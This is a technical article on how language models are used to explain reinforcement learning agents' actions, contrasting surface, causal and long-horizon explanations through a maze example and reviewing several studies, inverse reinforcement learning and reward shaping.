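# What language models can and cannot explain about a reinforcement learning agent: immediate reasons, causes and long-term objectives

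## What a reinforcement learning agent does and what it means to explain it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A trained agent can play a game or steer a robot well and still be hard to understand, because what it has learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Researchers have built tools to explain what such agents do, and some newer ones use a language model to write the explanation in plain words. Critics complain that explanations of this kind are incomplete. For example, "It went east because the key is to the east" may fit everything an observer can see, but it does not establish that the key influenced the move, and it omits what the agent needed the key for.

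### States, actions and returns

At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, such as its position in a maze and the locations of objects. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero for many steps in a row. The policy, written π, is the rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in a given state.

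*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning using the usual formal framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the history that affects what happens next. The agent doesn't know the transition and reward functions at the start and can learn about them only through experience.

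Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, each weighted down the later it comes:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, but as γ gets close to 1, a reward a hundred steps away counts nearly as much as one now.

The state value, V(s), is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return it gets if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both are averages because the environment, and often the policy, involves chance.

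### An agent at a junction

Put an agent at a junction in a small maze. If it goes west, its first action takes a coin worth 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. If it goes east, its second action picks up a key and its fifth opens a door worth 10. The key itself earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, so the reward on the nth action has a weight of 0.9^(n−1), and the two choices compare like this:

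$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{west}) = 1 \times 0.9^0 = 1$$

$$Q(\text{junction}, \text{east}) = 10 \times 0.9^4 = 6.561$$

A well-trained agent goes east. The second figure holds only if the agent goes on to open the door. If it wandered about without ever opening the door, the step east would be worth nothing. So the value of even a single step depends on what the agent does afterwards.

At the end of training, the agent's policy holds an entry like "at the junction, go east". The comparison between the coin's 1 and the door's 6.561 shaped that entry during training, but the policy keeps only the resulting action, not the two numbers or which one is larger.

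How much of this comparison is available in other agents depends on the training method. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into two classes. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly and produce a function that turns a state into action probabilities. Value-based methods learn the action values and then pick the action with the highest one. Some agents have one network for the policy and another for the values. A researcher who has the action values can read the 6.561 and the 1 directly, which helps, but 6.561 is only a total. A heap of coins worth 6.561, one step to the east, would give the same number with no key, door or waiting.

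A state and an action are not enough to explain a choice, even though an agent in a Markov decision process chooses on the basis of the present state alone. Suppose a second agent is trained in the same maze with a discount factor of 0.5. At the junction, going east is now worth 10 × 0.5^4 = 0.625, less than the coin, so the well-trained agent goes west. (The preference flips where 10γ^4 = 1, at a γ of about 0.56.) The state and the rewards are the same as for the first agent, but the action is the opposite. The state is the only input the policy needs, but how the policy maps that state to an action depends on training, which no description of the maze includes.

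### Kinds of explanation

Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and reports no consensus on how to classify the methods, but most schemes distinguish explanations by scope and timing. In scope, a local explanation accounts for a single choice, such as the turn at the junction, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. In timing, an intrinsic explanation is built into the agent, because its designers gave the policy a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from an additional tool, applied after training to an agent that people cannot read directly.

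A common post-hoc tool is a surrogate, a simpler model (again often a decision tree) that researchers train to imitate the agent. Surrogates can match the original closely and perform reasonably well, but as Milani and colleagues point out, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". For example, a tree with the single rule "at the junction, go east" copies the agent's turn without error but leaves out the door.

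This is why the difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it believable, and faithful if it is true to the process that produced the action. The field has a measure called fidelity, but it is often weaker than its name suggests. For readable policies, Qing and colleagues describe it as the distance between the original policy and the readable one. This measures agreement in behaviour, but two policies can agree on every action while computing them differently. For explanations of single decisions, they describe a more demanding test, which alters the agent's actions in the states that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the return changes. When the agent is forced west at the junction, its return falls from 6.561 to 1. This confirms that the turn mattered but doesn't explain why the agent made it.

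Explanations in ordinary language can sound convincing without reflecting how the agent chose its action, a risk researchers noticed before large language models were used to write them. Milani and colleagues discuss systems that were trained on pairs of actions and human-written explanations, and so learned to produce the kind of reasons a person would give. They warn against rationalisations that are "plausible but not valid". Such text may increase a user's trust in the agent, but that trust is unfounded unless the text is tied to the agent's actual decision-making.

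### Surface, causal and long-horizon accounts

A state-to-action explanation accounts for one action by features of the state in which the agent took it, such as "It went east because the key is to the east." It is a *surface explanation* if it fits the state and the action but does not establish what caused the choice or what later outcome the choice served. The sentence about the key may be true, but someone could write it without finding out whether it is.

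A *causal account* specifies what would change, and how, if a stated factor changed. One can test the key's role by removing it, leaving the rest of the maze unchanged, and putting the agent back at the junction. Without a key the door stays shut, so the coin is the best reward available, and an agent that responds to the key should now go west. If it still goes east, the key's presence did not cause the turn, however sensible that explanation sounded. Perhaps going east was always rewarded during training and the agent learned only the direction. A deliberate change like this is an intervention. The related claim about one particular run, that the agent would have gone west had there been no key, is a counterfactual.

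Watching the agent for longer is no substitute. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) gives two properties that separate a causal dependency from a correlation. A causal dependency has a direction, from cause to effect, and it excludes the distorting influence of third factors. Suppose that in a hundred recorded mazes the key and the door always lie on the same side. The agent's turns will correlate with both, and counting them will not show which one the agent responds to. The layout of the mazes is a confounder, a third factor that determines the positions of both the key and the door.

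A *long-horizon account* ties a present action to later actions and outcomes. An example at the junction would be that the agent went east because the key opens a door worth 10 on the fifth action, and at this discount factor that reward is worth 6.561, compared with 1 for the coin. Whether an account is long-horizon is separate from whether it is global. This example is local because it concerns one turn on one occasion, while "The agent always heads for keys" is global but includes no later outcome.

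Nor does either of the deeper accounts bring the other with it. Someone who removes the key and sees the agent go west has learned that the key mattered, and has not learned what it was for. Someone who traces the eastern route to the door has learned where the action leads. Whether the door played any part in the choice is a further question, and a hard one, since agents with different objectives can take the same actions. (An objective is the outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, and it may differ from the reward the agent was trained on.)

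### Who makes the complaint, and on what grounds

Baier, Keane and colleagues state the problem most directly in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They observe that much of explainable AI was developed for systems that make one isolated decision, such as classifying an image, and that researchers later applied the methods to agents. Their example is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it influenced the output. One way to do this is to blur a patch of the agent's input image and measure how much its action probabilities change. If blurring the key makes the agent much less likely to choose "east", the key gets a high score. Baier and colleagues accept that the method may reveal which features influenced the action, but object that it does not clarify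 how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what may follow.

That objection needs no experiment to support it, because the method's score for the key contains no term for the door. It is also narrower than the general complaint. Blurring the key is a small intervention on the agent's input, so feature attribution can provide some causal information, but it leaves out the later outcome. A language model that receives only the state and the action has less information than that.

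Their remedy is to explain at the level of sequential decision-making, where an agent makes a series of related choices and each may depend on earlier choices, present observations and projected future states. They note that research on automated planning did something similar decades ago. A planner can justify a step by a causal link, which records how one action in a plan contributes to another. For example, the reason for picking up a key is that it makes it possible to open the door. But a planner can find such links because it works from an explicit model of the task. The agent at the junction learned from experience and may have no model of the task that anyone can inspect.

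Milani and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis four years earlier. They sorted the literature into three groups by what the explanation covers: the features behind a single action, the training experience or task components behind the behaviour, and the agent's long-term behaviour. They say that feature-based explanations supply the "immediate context" of a decision, and that explanations of longer-term behaviour are important but less studied. Their table lists nine publications on long-term behaviour and more than twice as many on features, but the ratio is only a rough guide because they chose the sample to be representative rather than complete. They also ask authors to state plainly which questions a method can answer, so that users do not infer causes from an explanation that supplies only correlations.

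Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, sort explanations into orders that help describe this shortfall. A zero-order explanation, such as "because the key is to the east", covers the agent's immediate reaction to its environment and gives no sign of any intention. A first-order explanation justifies the behaviour by the agent's current goal. Higher orders add what the agent predicts other actors will do, and then what it thinks they expect of it. They argue that most work on explainable AI is zero-order.

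Dazeley and colleagues build the scale into their Causal XRL Framework ("XRL" is short for explainable reinforcement learning), a map of what can cause what when an agent acts. Outcomes come from the agent's actions or from events outside its control, and actions come from its goals. Goals depend on the agent's current internal priorities, called its disposition, which in turn depend on its perception of the situation and the expectations placed on it. To review existing research, they needed only a simpler version without goals, in which perception leads directly to action and action to outcome. In their survey, Qing and colleagues call the full framework clear and rigorous, but add that existing work fits only a much simpler form of it because that work mostly treats perceptions and actions as the causes of outcomes. Their remark draws on the framework, so it is better read as agreement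 with Dazeley and colleagues than as separate evidence.

Dazeley and colleagues defend the cut-down version by pointing out that in the standard setting the agent has one preset goal, which the user often knows already, so telling the user that an action serves the goal adds nothing. It would indeed be pointless to say that the agent went east to maximise its return. But a user can know the maze's whole reward scheme, including the coin and the door, and still not see why an agent walks away from a coin one step off. Besides the goal, the user needs to know how this action leads to the reward by way of the key.

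Dazeley and colleagues think reinforcement learning is well placed to fill the gap. An image classifier treats each picture as a separate case, whereas an agent reaches its next state because of its last action, so a chain of transitions has a kind of causation built in. They suggest that such chains could show why an agent chose its actions in the light of a long-term goal. This works for the part of the problem that lies outside the agent, since the chain from junction to key to door shows what going east brings about. But the chain doesn't show what happened inside the agent when it chose to go east. Progress on the causal part of the programme has also been slow, and five years later Zhang and colleagues still describe the use of causal inference to explain reinforcement learning as sparse.

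## How a language model is given a state and an action to explain

People usually prompt the language model with a description of a state and the action the agent took in it, because the model cannot read the agent's reasons from its network's weights. In a 2024 survey of how language models can assist reinforcement learning, Cao, Zhao and colleagues call a model in this role a "policy interpreter". For the agent at the junction, the prompt might state that a coin lies one step to the west and a key to the east, and that the agent went east. The model has to write a reason based on those facts and its prior expectations about agents in mazes.

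Researchers have varied this method, and their choices determine what an explanation can be faithful to. Some add numbers from the agent's network, or the path through a decision tree that imitates the agent. Some hide the action from the language model. Others use the language model only to interpret the user's question and leave most of the explaining to ordinary software.

### A prompt about a single step

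In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) explained agents in two standard test problems. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a craft on a pad by firing a left, right or main engine, or doing nothing. The state is eight numbers that give the craft's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The researchers ran trained agents in both problems, recorded state-action pairs, and chose 15 representative states from each to explain.

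To each pair they added a feature attribution, which they computed with Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. The method starts from a baseline x′, an uninformative input such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it tracks how steeply the network's output F (here, its score for the chosen action) responds to each feature. The attribution for feature i is

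$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the total change in the output among the features.

Suppose the agent at the junction has two inputs: k is 1 if there is a key to the east, and p is 1 if the eastern passage is open. Suppose also that its score for going east is F = 2k + 4kp. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, they both equal α on the way up. The slope for k is 2 + 4α, which averages 4, and the slope for p is 4α, which averages 2. So the key gets 4 and the passage gets 2. But if the baseline is a maze with the key present and the passage shut, the key gets 0 and the passage gets 4, although the network, the state and the action haven't changed. An attribution is always relative to a baseline that someone picked. Neither version mentions the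 door, which isn't an input in this example. (If it were, the method could report that the door's position affected the choice, but not that the agent would go on to open it.)

The rest of the prompt is background that the researchers wrote themselves. For Lunar Lander, it gives the goal as landing safely on a pad at the centre, describes how each engine affects the craft's speed and tilt, and warns against common mistakes, such as thinking that the left engine corrects a positive tilt. The state, the action and the attributions follow. The prompt ends with instructions that take the model through the craft's position, movement and tilt and require it to explain how the action "helps with the goal of reaching the pad and landing safely".

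The prompt leaves out everything before and after the chosen step. It also leaves out the probabilities that the agent gave to the other actions, so the language model cannot tell a confident choice from a near tie. The prompt doesn't include the training algorithm's estimates of future return either.

If the prompt states the agent's goal, the language model might explain that the agent fired the left engine to reduce its tilt and move towards the pad, so that it could land safely. The researchers supplied the part about landing, so the explanation doesn't show that the agent has this long-term objective. The same prompt would tend to produce the same explanation even if the agent had learned to avoid crashes by hovering near the pad.

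Belouadah and colleagues compared three ways of getting an explanation. The simplest is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through the instructions step by step and answers in one pass.

Their second method is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves. In a game, the search plays moves forward to see how they turn out. Here it rewrites text instead. A language model drafts an explanation, criticises the draft, rewrites it and scores the result, and each rewrite becomes a new branch of a tree. A draft's quality Q is halfway between its average score and its lowest score, which penalises drafts that sometimes score badly. The search then picks the draft with the highest value of

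$$\mathrm{UCT}(n) = Q(n) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_v + \varepsilon}}$$

where n_v is the number of times it has visited draft n, N is the number of visits to the draft's parent, c sets how much to favour neglected drafts, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. After four rounds it returns the best draft. At no point does anything simulate the lander, so the search can correct a muddled account of the step but can't find out what the step led to.

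The third method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote explanations for 500 state-action pairs in each problem. The researchers checked these by hand, then used them to train GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. The fine-tuned models receive only the state, the action and the attributions, since they learned the background, including the goal, from the examples.

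### What the scores reward

Human experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on two scales. Soundness is 2 if the explanation describes the physics correctly and connects the action to the stated goal, 1 if it is vague or incomplete, and 0 if it contains an error. Fidelity is 2 if the explanation names the features with the highest attributions, 1 if it names some of them, and 0 if it names none or its Soundness is 0.

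By Belouadah and colleagues' own summary, search raised the Soundness of larger models by 23% on average and their Fidelity by 17%, while fine-tuning raised the two scores of smaller models by 58% and 52%. They don't spell out how they calculated these averages, and the scores for each model are easier to interpret. These are the averages for Lunar Lander, with Soundness first and Fidelity second:

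| Model | Single prompt | Tree search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 / 1.51 | 1.90 / 1.87 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 / 1.36 | 1.57 / 1.51 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.81 / 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |

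The weaker models often got the physics wrong, and did so more often in Lunar Lander, the harder problem, than in CartPole. With a single prompt, the share of unsound explanations was 33 percentage points higher in Lunar Lander for GPT-4o and 48 points higher for the 70B Llama model. Search did little for the small models because they scored their own drafts inaccurately. The 70B model's Soundness rose from 1.22 to 1.90 when DeepSeek R1 did the scoring, but only to 1.27 when R1 wrote just the criticism. Adding search to the fine-tuned 8B model lowered its Soundness from 1.90 to 1.48.

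But o1-preview, a model from 2024, got full marks with a single prompt. The errors this test detects are therefore mostly made by older or smaller models, and newer ones would probably get full marks too. Whether they would also be explaining the agent depends on what the test measures.

The two scores in each cell of the table are nearly the same, partly because an unsound explanation automatically gets 0 for Fidelity. The prompt also includes the attributions and an instruction to stay consistent with them, so a model that gets the physics right only has to mention the two or three largest. Fidelity means agreement with the attribution vector, so "It went east because there is a key to the east and the passage is open" would get full marks at the junction. The vector describes one step, so the score doesn't depend on what the explanation says or omits about later steps. Soundness requires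 a link to the objective, but a model can provide one by repeating the goal in the prompt.

Fidelity also assumes that the attributions are accurate. The method cannot guarantee that they give the "faithful, fine-grained insight into the agent's internal reasoning" that Belouadah and colleagues describe. Researchers had already run into this problem with saliency maps, which show feature attributions by highlighting the influential regions of an image. People who studied Atari-playing agents often inferred a strategy from these maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such inferences by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the agent bats a ball at a wall of bricks, a highlighted region around a gap in the wall had suggested that the agent was aiming for the gap. When they moved the gap, the pattern of highlighting did not reliably move with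 it. They concluded that saliency maps are best treated as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses, which still need testing.

A sentence written from an attribution vector has the same weakness as a saliency map, but it is harder to notice. People looking at a saliency map know that they are interpreting a picture, while those who read "because it was tilting left" may not know that "because" stands for a number that depends on a baseline.

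Scoring explanations by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also tried an automatic judge, which took the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their abstract reports a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. The figures in the results section are lower, with kappas of 0.627 for Soundness and 0.611 for Fidelity, and rank correlations of 0.824 and 0.765. The judge matched the human Soundness score exactly in 76.3% of cases, only slightly more often than a judge that always answered 2, which would have matched in 74.7% because 148 of the 198 explanations had a human score of 2.

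The judge recognised 66% of the unsound explanations but only one of the 12 that the experts had given a 1 for Soundness. Sometimes it was too literal, and treated "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement". In other cases it gave full marks to an explanation that made a few correct and fluent statements but was vague about the rest. The second mistake matters more here because state-to-action methods tend to produce explanations that are accurate about the present step and vague about everything else. The judge did better on obvious faults. When the researchers planted logical errors in good explanations to make the test more balanced, it identified 76 of 95 unsound ones.

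### Hiding the action from the explainer

An explainer that knows the action can always find something in the state to justify it. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the action being explained out of the prompt. The explainer receives the trajectory so far (earlier states, actions and rewards) and a request to analyse the reasoning behind the agent's decision. Its reward depends on how well a reader could infer the real action from its explanation.

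During training, three small language models, which Yang and colleagues call proxies, each read the trajectory and the explanation and score every action the agent might have taken. These scores are noisy, and the proxies sometimes miss a good explanation, so the researchers don't use the scores directly as the reward. They train another network, a rectified flow, to produce scores like those a less error-prone reader might give.

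A rectified flow learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Let z₁ be a proxy's list of scores, with one entry per action, and let z₀ be a list of random numbers of the same length. The points on the straight line between them are

$$z_t = t\,z_1 + (1-t)\,z_0, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network φ sees a point on this line, the time t, the trajectory c and the explanation y, and it learns to predict the direction from noise to data by minimising

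$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(z_1 - z_0) - \varphi(t, z_t \mid c, y)\big\|^2$$

The researchers train the flow only on cases in which a proxy ranked the true action first. After training, they start from fresh noise and follow φ to a new list of scores. They repeat this several times, because different starting points represent different readers' opinions. The reward is the average score for the action the agent took. They also calculate the reward after each sentence of the explanation, so that each sentence is credited with how much it improves the guess.

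Yang and colleagues prove that this can bring the reward closer to human judgement. If each proxy's scores equal a human's plus Gaussian noise of size σ_r, and the flow starts from noise of size σ, the distance between the flow's scores and the human ones is at most

$$\varepsilon + L\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\;|\sigma - \sigma_r|$$

where ε is the error in fitting the proxies, |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, and L is a constant that is often about 1. A model that simply copies the proxies has the larger bound ε′ + √|𝒜| σ_r, with ε′ its own fitting error. The advantage depends on the errors really being Gaussian and on a good guess for σ, which the researchers set to 1. Even if both conditions hold, what the flow recovers is how a human reader would judge the explanation. The theorem places no bound on the distance between the explanation and the agent's own computation.

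The explanations became more informative. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the game StarCraft II, GPT-4o read the finished explanations and identified the agent's action 76.4% of the time. The figure was 64.0% when the researchers used the proxies' scores directly as the reward, 72.2% for the best competing method, and 45.5% for explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini without special training. Some explanations include an explicit guess at the action, so the researchers masked these guesses and tested again. Accuracy fell only to 74.3%, so most of the information was in the reasons.

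Human readers did even better with the method, identifying the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best competing method. But that test used MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, so the "decision" was an answer rather than an agent's action. The 45 participants each read three samples.

Hiding the action makes it much harder to get a high score by rationalising. It also tests something useful, since a person who can predict an agent can work safely beside it. Predicting an action is still different from explaining it. Suppose the agent at the junction has ignored every coin so far. "It has passed up every coin, so it will pass up this one" would let most readers guess "east" and would get a high reward, without giving any reason for the behaviour. The explainer also learned what a reason looks like from another language model, o1-mini. Before the reinforcement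 learning, the researchers trained it on explanations that o1-mini had written after being shown the correct decision, which is the situation their method is meant to avoid.

### Explanations from a template

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a much smaller task. One of the paper's agents adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas. A user can ask it "When will you uptilt?", and the language model turns the question into a database query that retrieves the matching cases from 10,000 recorded time steps.

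The remaining steps use ordinary algorithms. For each feature, a small decision tree finds thresholds that separate the agent's actions well, and the program uses them to replace numbers with levels such as "low" or "high". It then groups similar states, drops the rare ones, and keeps the features whose level is the same throughout a group. Finally, it uses a template to write out the result, for example that the agent tilts the antenna up when throughput is low, interference is below medium, and signal strength is between low and medium. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for the writing step, but the models omitted some of the data and misreported some of the rest.

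The method covers many states at once and cannot invent a motive. But it treats the recorded steps as separate cases and ignores their order, so it can't connect an action to a later one. The summary also doesn't use the recorded rewards.

Its evaluation is the strictest of those described here. The researchers convert the text back into rules, then measure what share of states the text covers, how often the rules agree with the agent's recorded actions, and how well the rules perform when they control the system. If a state fits conditions that the text lists under several actions, the rules choose the action that the agent took most often under those conditions.

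How often a set of rules agreed with the agent did not reliably indicate how much reward the rules would earn. In CartPole, two-level rules agreed with the agent on 73.2% of steps but earned only 17.4% of the highest reward in that environment. Terra and colleagues point out that a few mistakes in critical states can ruin a whole episode, because each action determines the next state. In the antenna environment, one set of rules matched the agent's actions 80.2% of the time and earned 10.10 over an episode, while a cruder set that matched only 70.4% earned more, at 10.88, close to the agent's own 11.08.

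Running the rules for whole episodes measures long-term consequences, which no score of a single step can do, but it doesn't show that the text contains the agent's aim. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to climb a steep hill, and the only way is to reverse up the opposite slope first to build up speed. The rules with five levels per feature agreed with the agent on 91.6% of steps and reached the top in some episodes. A rule such as "push left when the speed is low and the position is medium" can be part of a successful climb, but it leaves out why a car that needs to go right should push left.

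### Sending the question to the right tool

A user who asks why an agent acted may want to know which input mattered, what the agent stood to gain, or what would have happened otherwise. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that chooses a tool to suit the question. It uses five copies of a language model, normally GPT-4.1, each with different instructions. A coordinator reads the question and selects the tool. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks whether it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests fixes. An explainer turns the tool's output into a short text, using a description of the system and of how to read the charts.

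The tools themselves are conventional software. One calculates feature attributions for the current action. Another runs a simulator forward to find the rewards that follow, and the simulator can also show what happens under a different action or policy. To separate the rewards, the coder rewrites the reward function so that it returns each component k on its own. The action value is then a sum of smaller values, one for each component:

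$$Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + \dots + Q_K(s,a), \qquad Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{0,k} + \gamma\, r_{1,k} + \gamma^2 r_{2,k} + \dots\big]$$

Here K is the number of components, and each Q_k has one term for each future step. At the junction, the decomposition would show a reward of 10 from the door on the fifth action and nothing before it. The total of 6.561 does not show this, and a state-action prompt also omits it because the door's reward arrives four steps after the state the prompt describes.

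Kim and colleagues tested the system on a quadruple tank, a standard problem in industrial control. Two pumps feed four connected tanks, and the agent has to keep the water in the lower two at target levels that change over time. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other. On 90 sample questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when its prompt included a few worked examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 88.7% of the time. They also requested ten alternative policies in each of seven trials, and the debugger greatly reduced the number of attempts and failures.

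These figures show that the system usually runs the analysis the user wanted. They don't measure whether the text describes the analysis correctly. The researchers judged that only by reading examples, which is a weak test, as one of the examples shows. The user asks why the agent doesn't temporarily take the opposite action to prevent the level in the first tank from briefly moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues report that the opposite action immediately reduced this problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second. The answer printed in their supplement omits the improvement and says that the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilises both tanks. A user would conclude that the idea had no merit, when it involved a trade-off.

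Another of their questions is what the agent is trying to achieve "in the long run". Using the simulated rewards, the system answers that the agent is mainly correcting the second tank's level, even though this requires some extra pumping, and will then balance its goals. This answer is better founded than one based on a state-action prompt could be, because the simulation includes the later rewards. It still describes what the action leads to rather than the agent's purpose in choosing it. The agent's long-run objective also weights the near future heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 seconds per step, more than half of the total weight in the return falls on the first seven steps, which cover 140 seconds of an 8,000-second run.

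The user also has to specify the alternative action or policy. The system can work out what would follow from it, but it can't start from an outcome and find the actions that would bring it about. Kim and colleagues leave this to future work. In their example, a user asks what would happen if the agent concentrated on a single component of the reward, without saying which actions that would involve. Questions about objectives often take this form, because the person asking knows what outcome they care about but not how to reach it.

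### When one step is enough

Explaining a single step from its state takes little compute. Belouadah and colleagues' basic method calls a language model once per state, compared with 16 times for their tree search, and fine-tuning the 8B Llama model took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. The approach also works on an existing agent without retraining it, and it produces a sentence, which an operator can use without learning to read attribution charts.

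It also suits a common kind of debugging. Suppose a lander fires its left engine when it is already tilting the wrong way, and the engineer wants to know which input led to that action. If the explanation points to horizontal speed, the agent may have learned to neglect tilt, or a sensor may be reporting speed on the wrong scale. The explanation doesn't have to be certain, because the engineer can change the suspect input and see whether the action changes. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps in this exploratory way.

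Not every task has a long horizon worth explaining. In CartPole, the agent gets the same reward for every step that the pole stays up, so "it pushed left to stop the pole falling left" covers nearly everything a user would want to know. Dazeley and colleagues point out that users often already know the goal, and this applies well to CartPole.

These experiments scored texts, predictions and choices of tool, but did not measure how quickly an engineer finds a fault, so the advantages are supported more by argument than by measurement. Some faults also can't be detected from any single step. If the agent at the junction goes west, the explanation "It went west because there is a coin one step away" is accurate and agrees with any sensible attribution, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. The mistake might be a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the door worth less than the coin. To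 find it, an engineer would need to know about the door, the four steps that follow a turn to the east, and how much the agent discounts later rewards.

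## Why the same actions fit different objectives

Suppose someone trains another agent in the junction maze, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and a coin worth 1, but gives it a reward of 2 for picking up the key and nothing for opening the door. Call this agent the key agent and the original the door agent. Suppose also that the eastern passage closes behind any agent that enters it, so neither can come back for the coin. The key agent picks up the key on its second action, so going east is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, compared with 1 for the coin. It goes east, and the two agents pass through the same states and take the same actions until they pick up the key.

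The door agent and the key agent would act differently if the maze had no door. The door agent would turn west for a reward of 1, since going east would earn it 0, while the key agent would still go east. But a record of only the steps they share cannot show which agent took them. The prompt for a language model would be the same for both agents, so the model would have no basis for explaining them differently. "It was on its way to the door" would be true only of the door agent. Which objective the explanation names depends on the language model's default guesses about goals.

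Removing the key, as in the earlier test of its influence, doesn't distinguish the two agents. Without the key, neither agent has anything to gain in the east, so both turn west. A feature attribution could also give the key a high score for both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the door or watch what the agents do after getting the key. Even watching may fail, because the key agent has nothing left to gain by then and might do anything, including walk to the door.

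### The rewards that fit a policy

Working backwards from an agent's behaviour to its reward is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the basic case, the environment has finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the researcher knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's whole policy. Let P_π hold the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, P_a the probabilities when it takes some other action a, and R the reward in each state. The policy is optimal if, for every a,

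$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state. The condition is therefore that, from every state, the agent's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because every state then has the same value. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that gives the observed policy the largest advantage over the alternatives. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it may also exclude the agent's real reward.

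One step gives much less information than a whole policy. Let the coin be worth c, the key k and the door d, with k and d at least zero. If an optimal agent goes east at the junction, all that follows is

$$0.9k + 0.6561d \ge c$$

The door agent satisfies this condition with c = 1, k = 0 and d = 10, and the key agent satisfies it with c = 1, k = 2 and d = 0. An agent whose only objective is to avoid coins also satisfies it.

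Some rewards are even harder to separate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a change to the reward called potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

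This never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms over a run that starts in s₀, discounting each as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The last term is zero if the episode ends, and shrinks to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Each return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), and the action values become Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best actions in every environment.

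Suppose the potential in the maze is 10 while the agent holds the key and has not opened the door, and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key now pays 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each of the next two steps costs 1, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and opening the door pays 10 − 10 = 0. The value of going east is

$$9 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 0.81 - 1 \times 0.729 = 6.561$$

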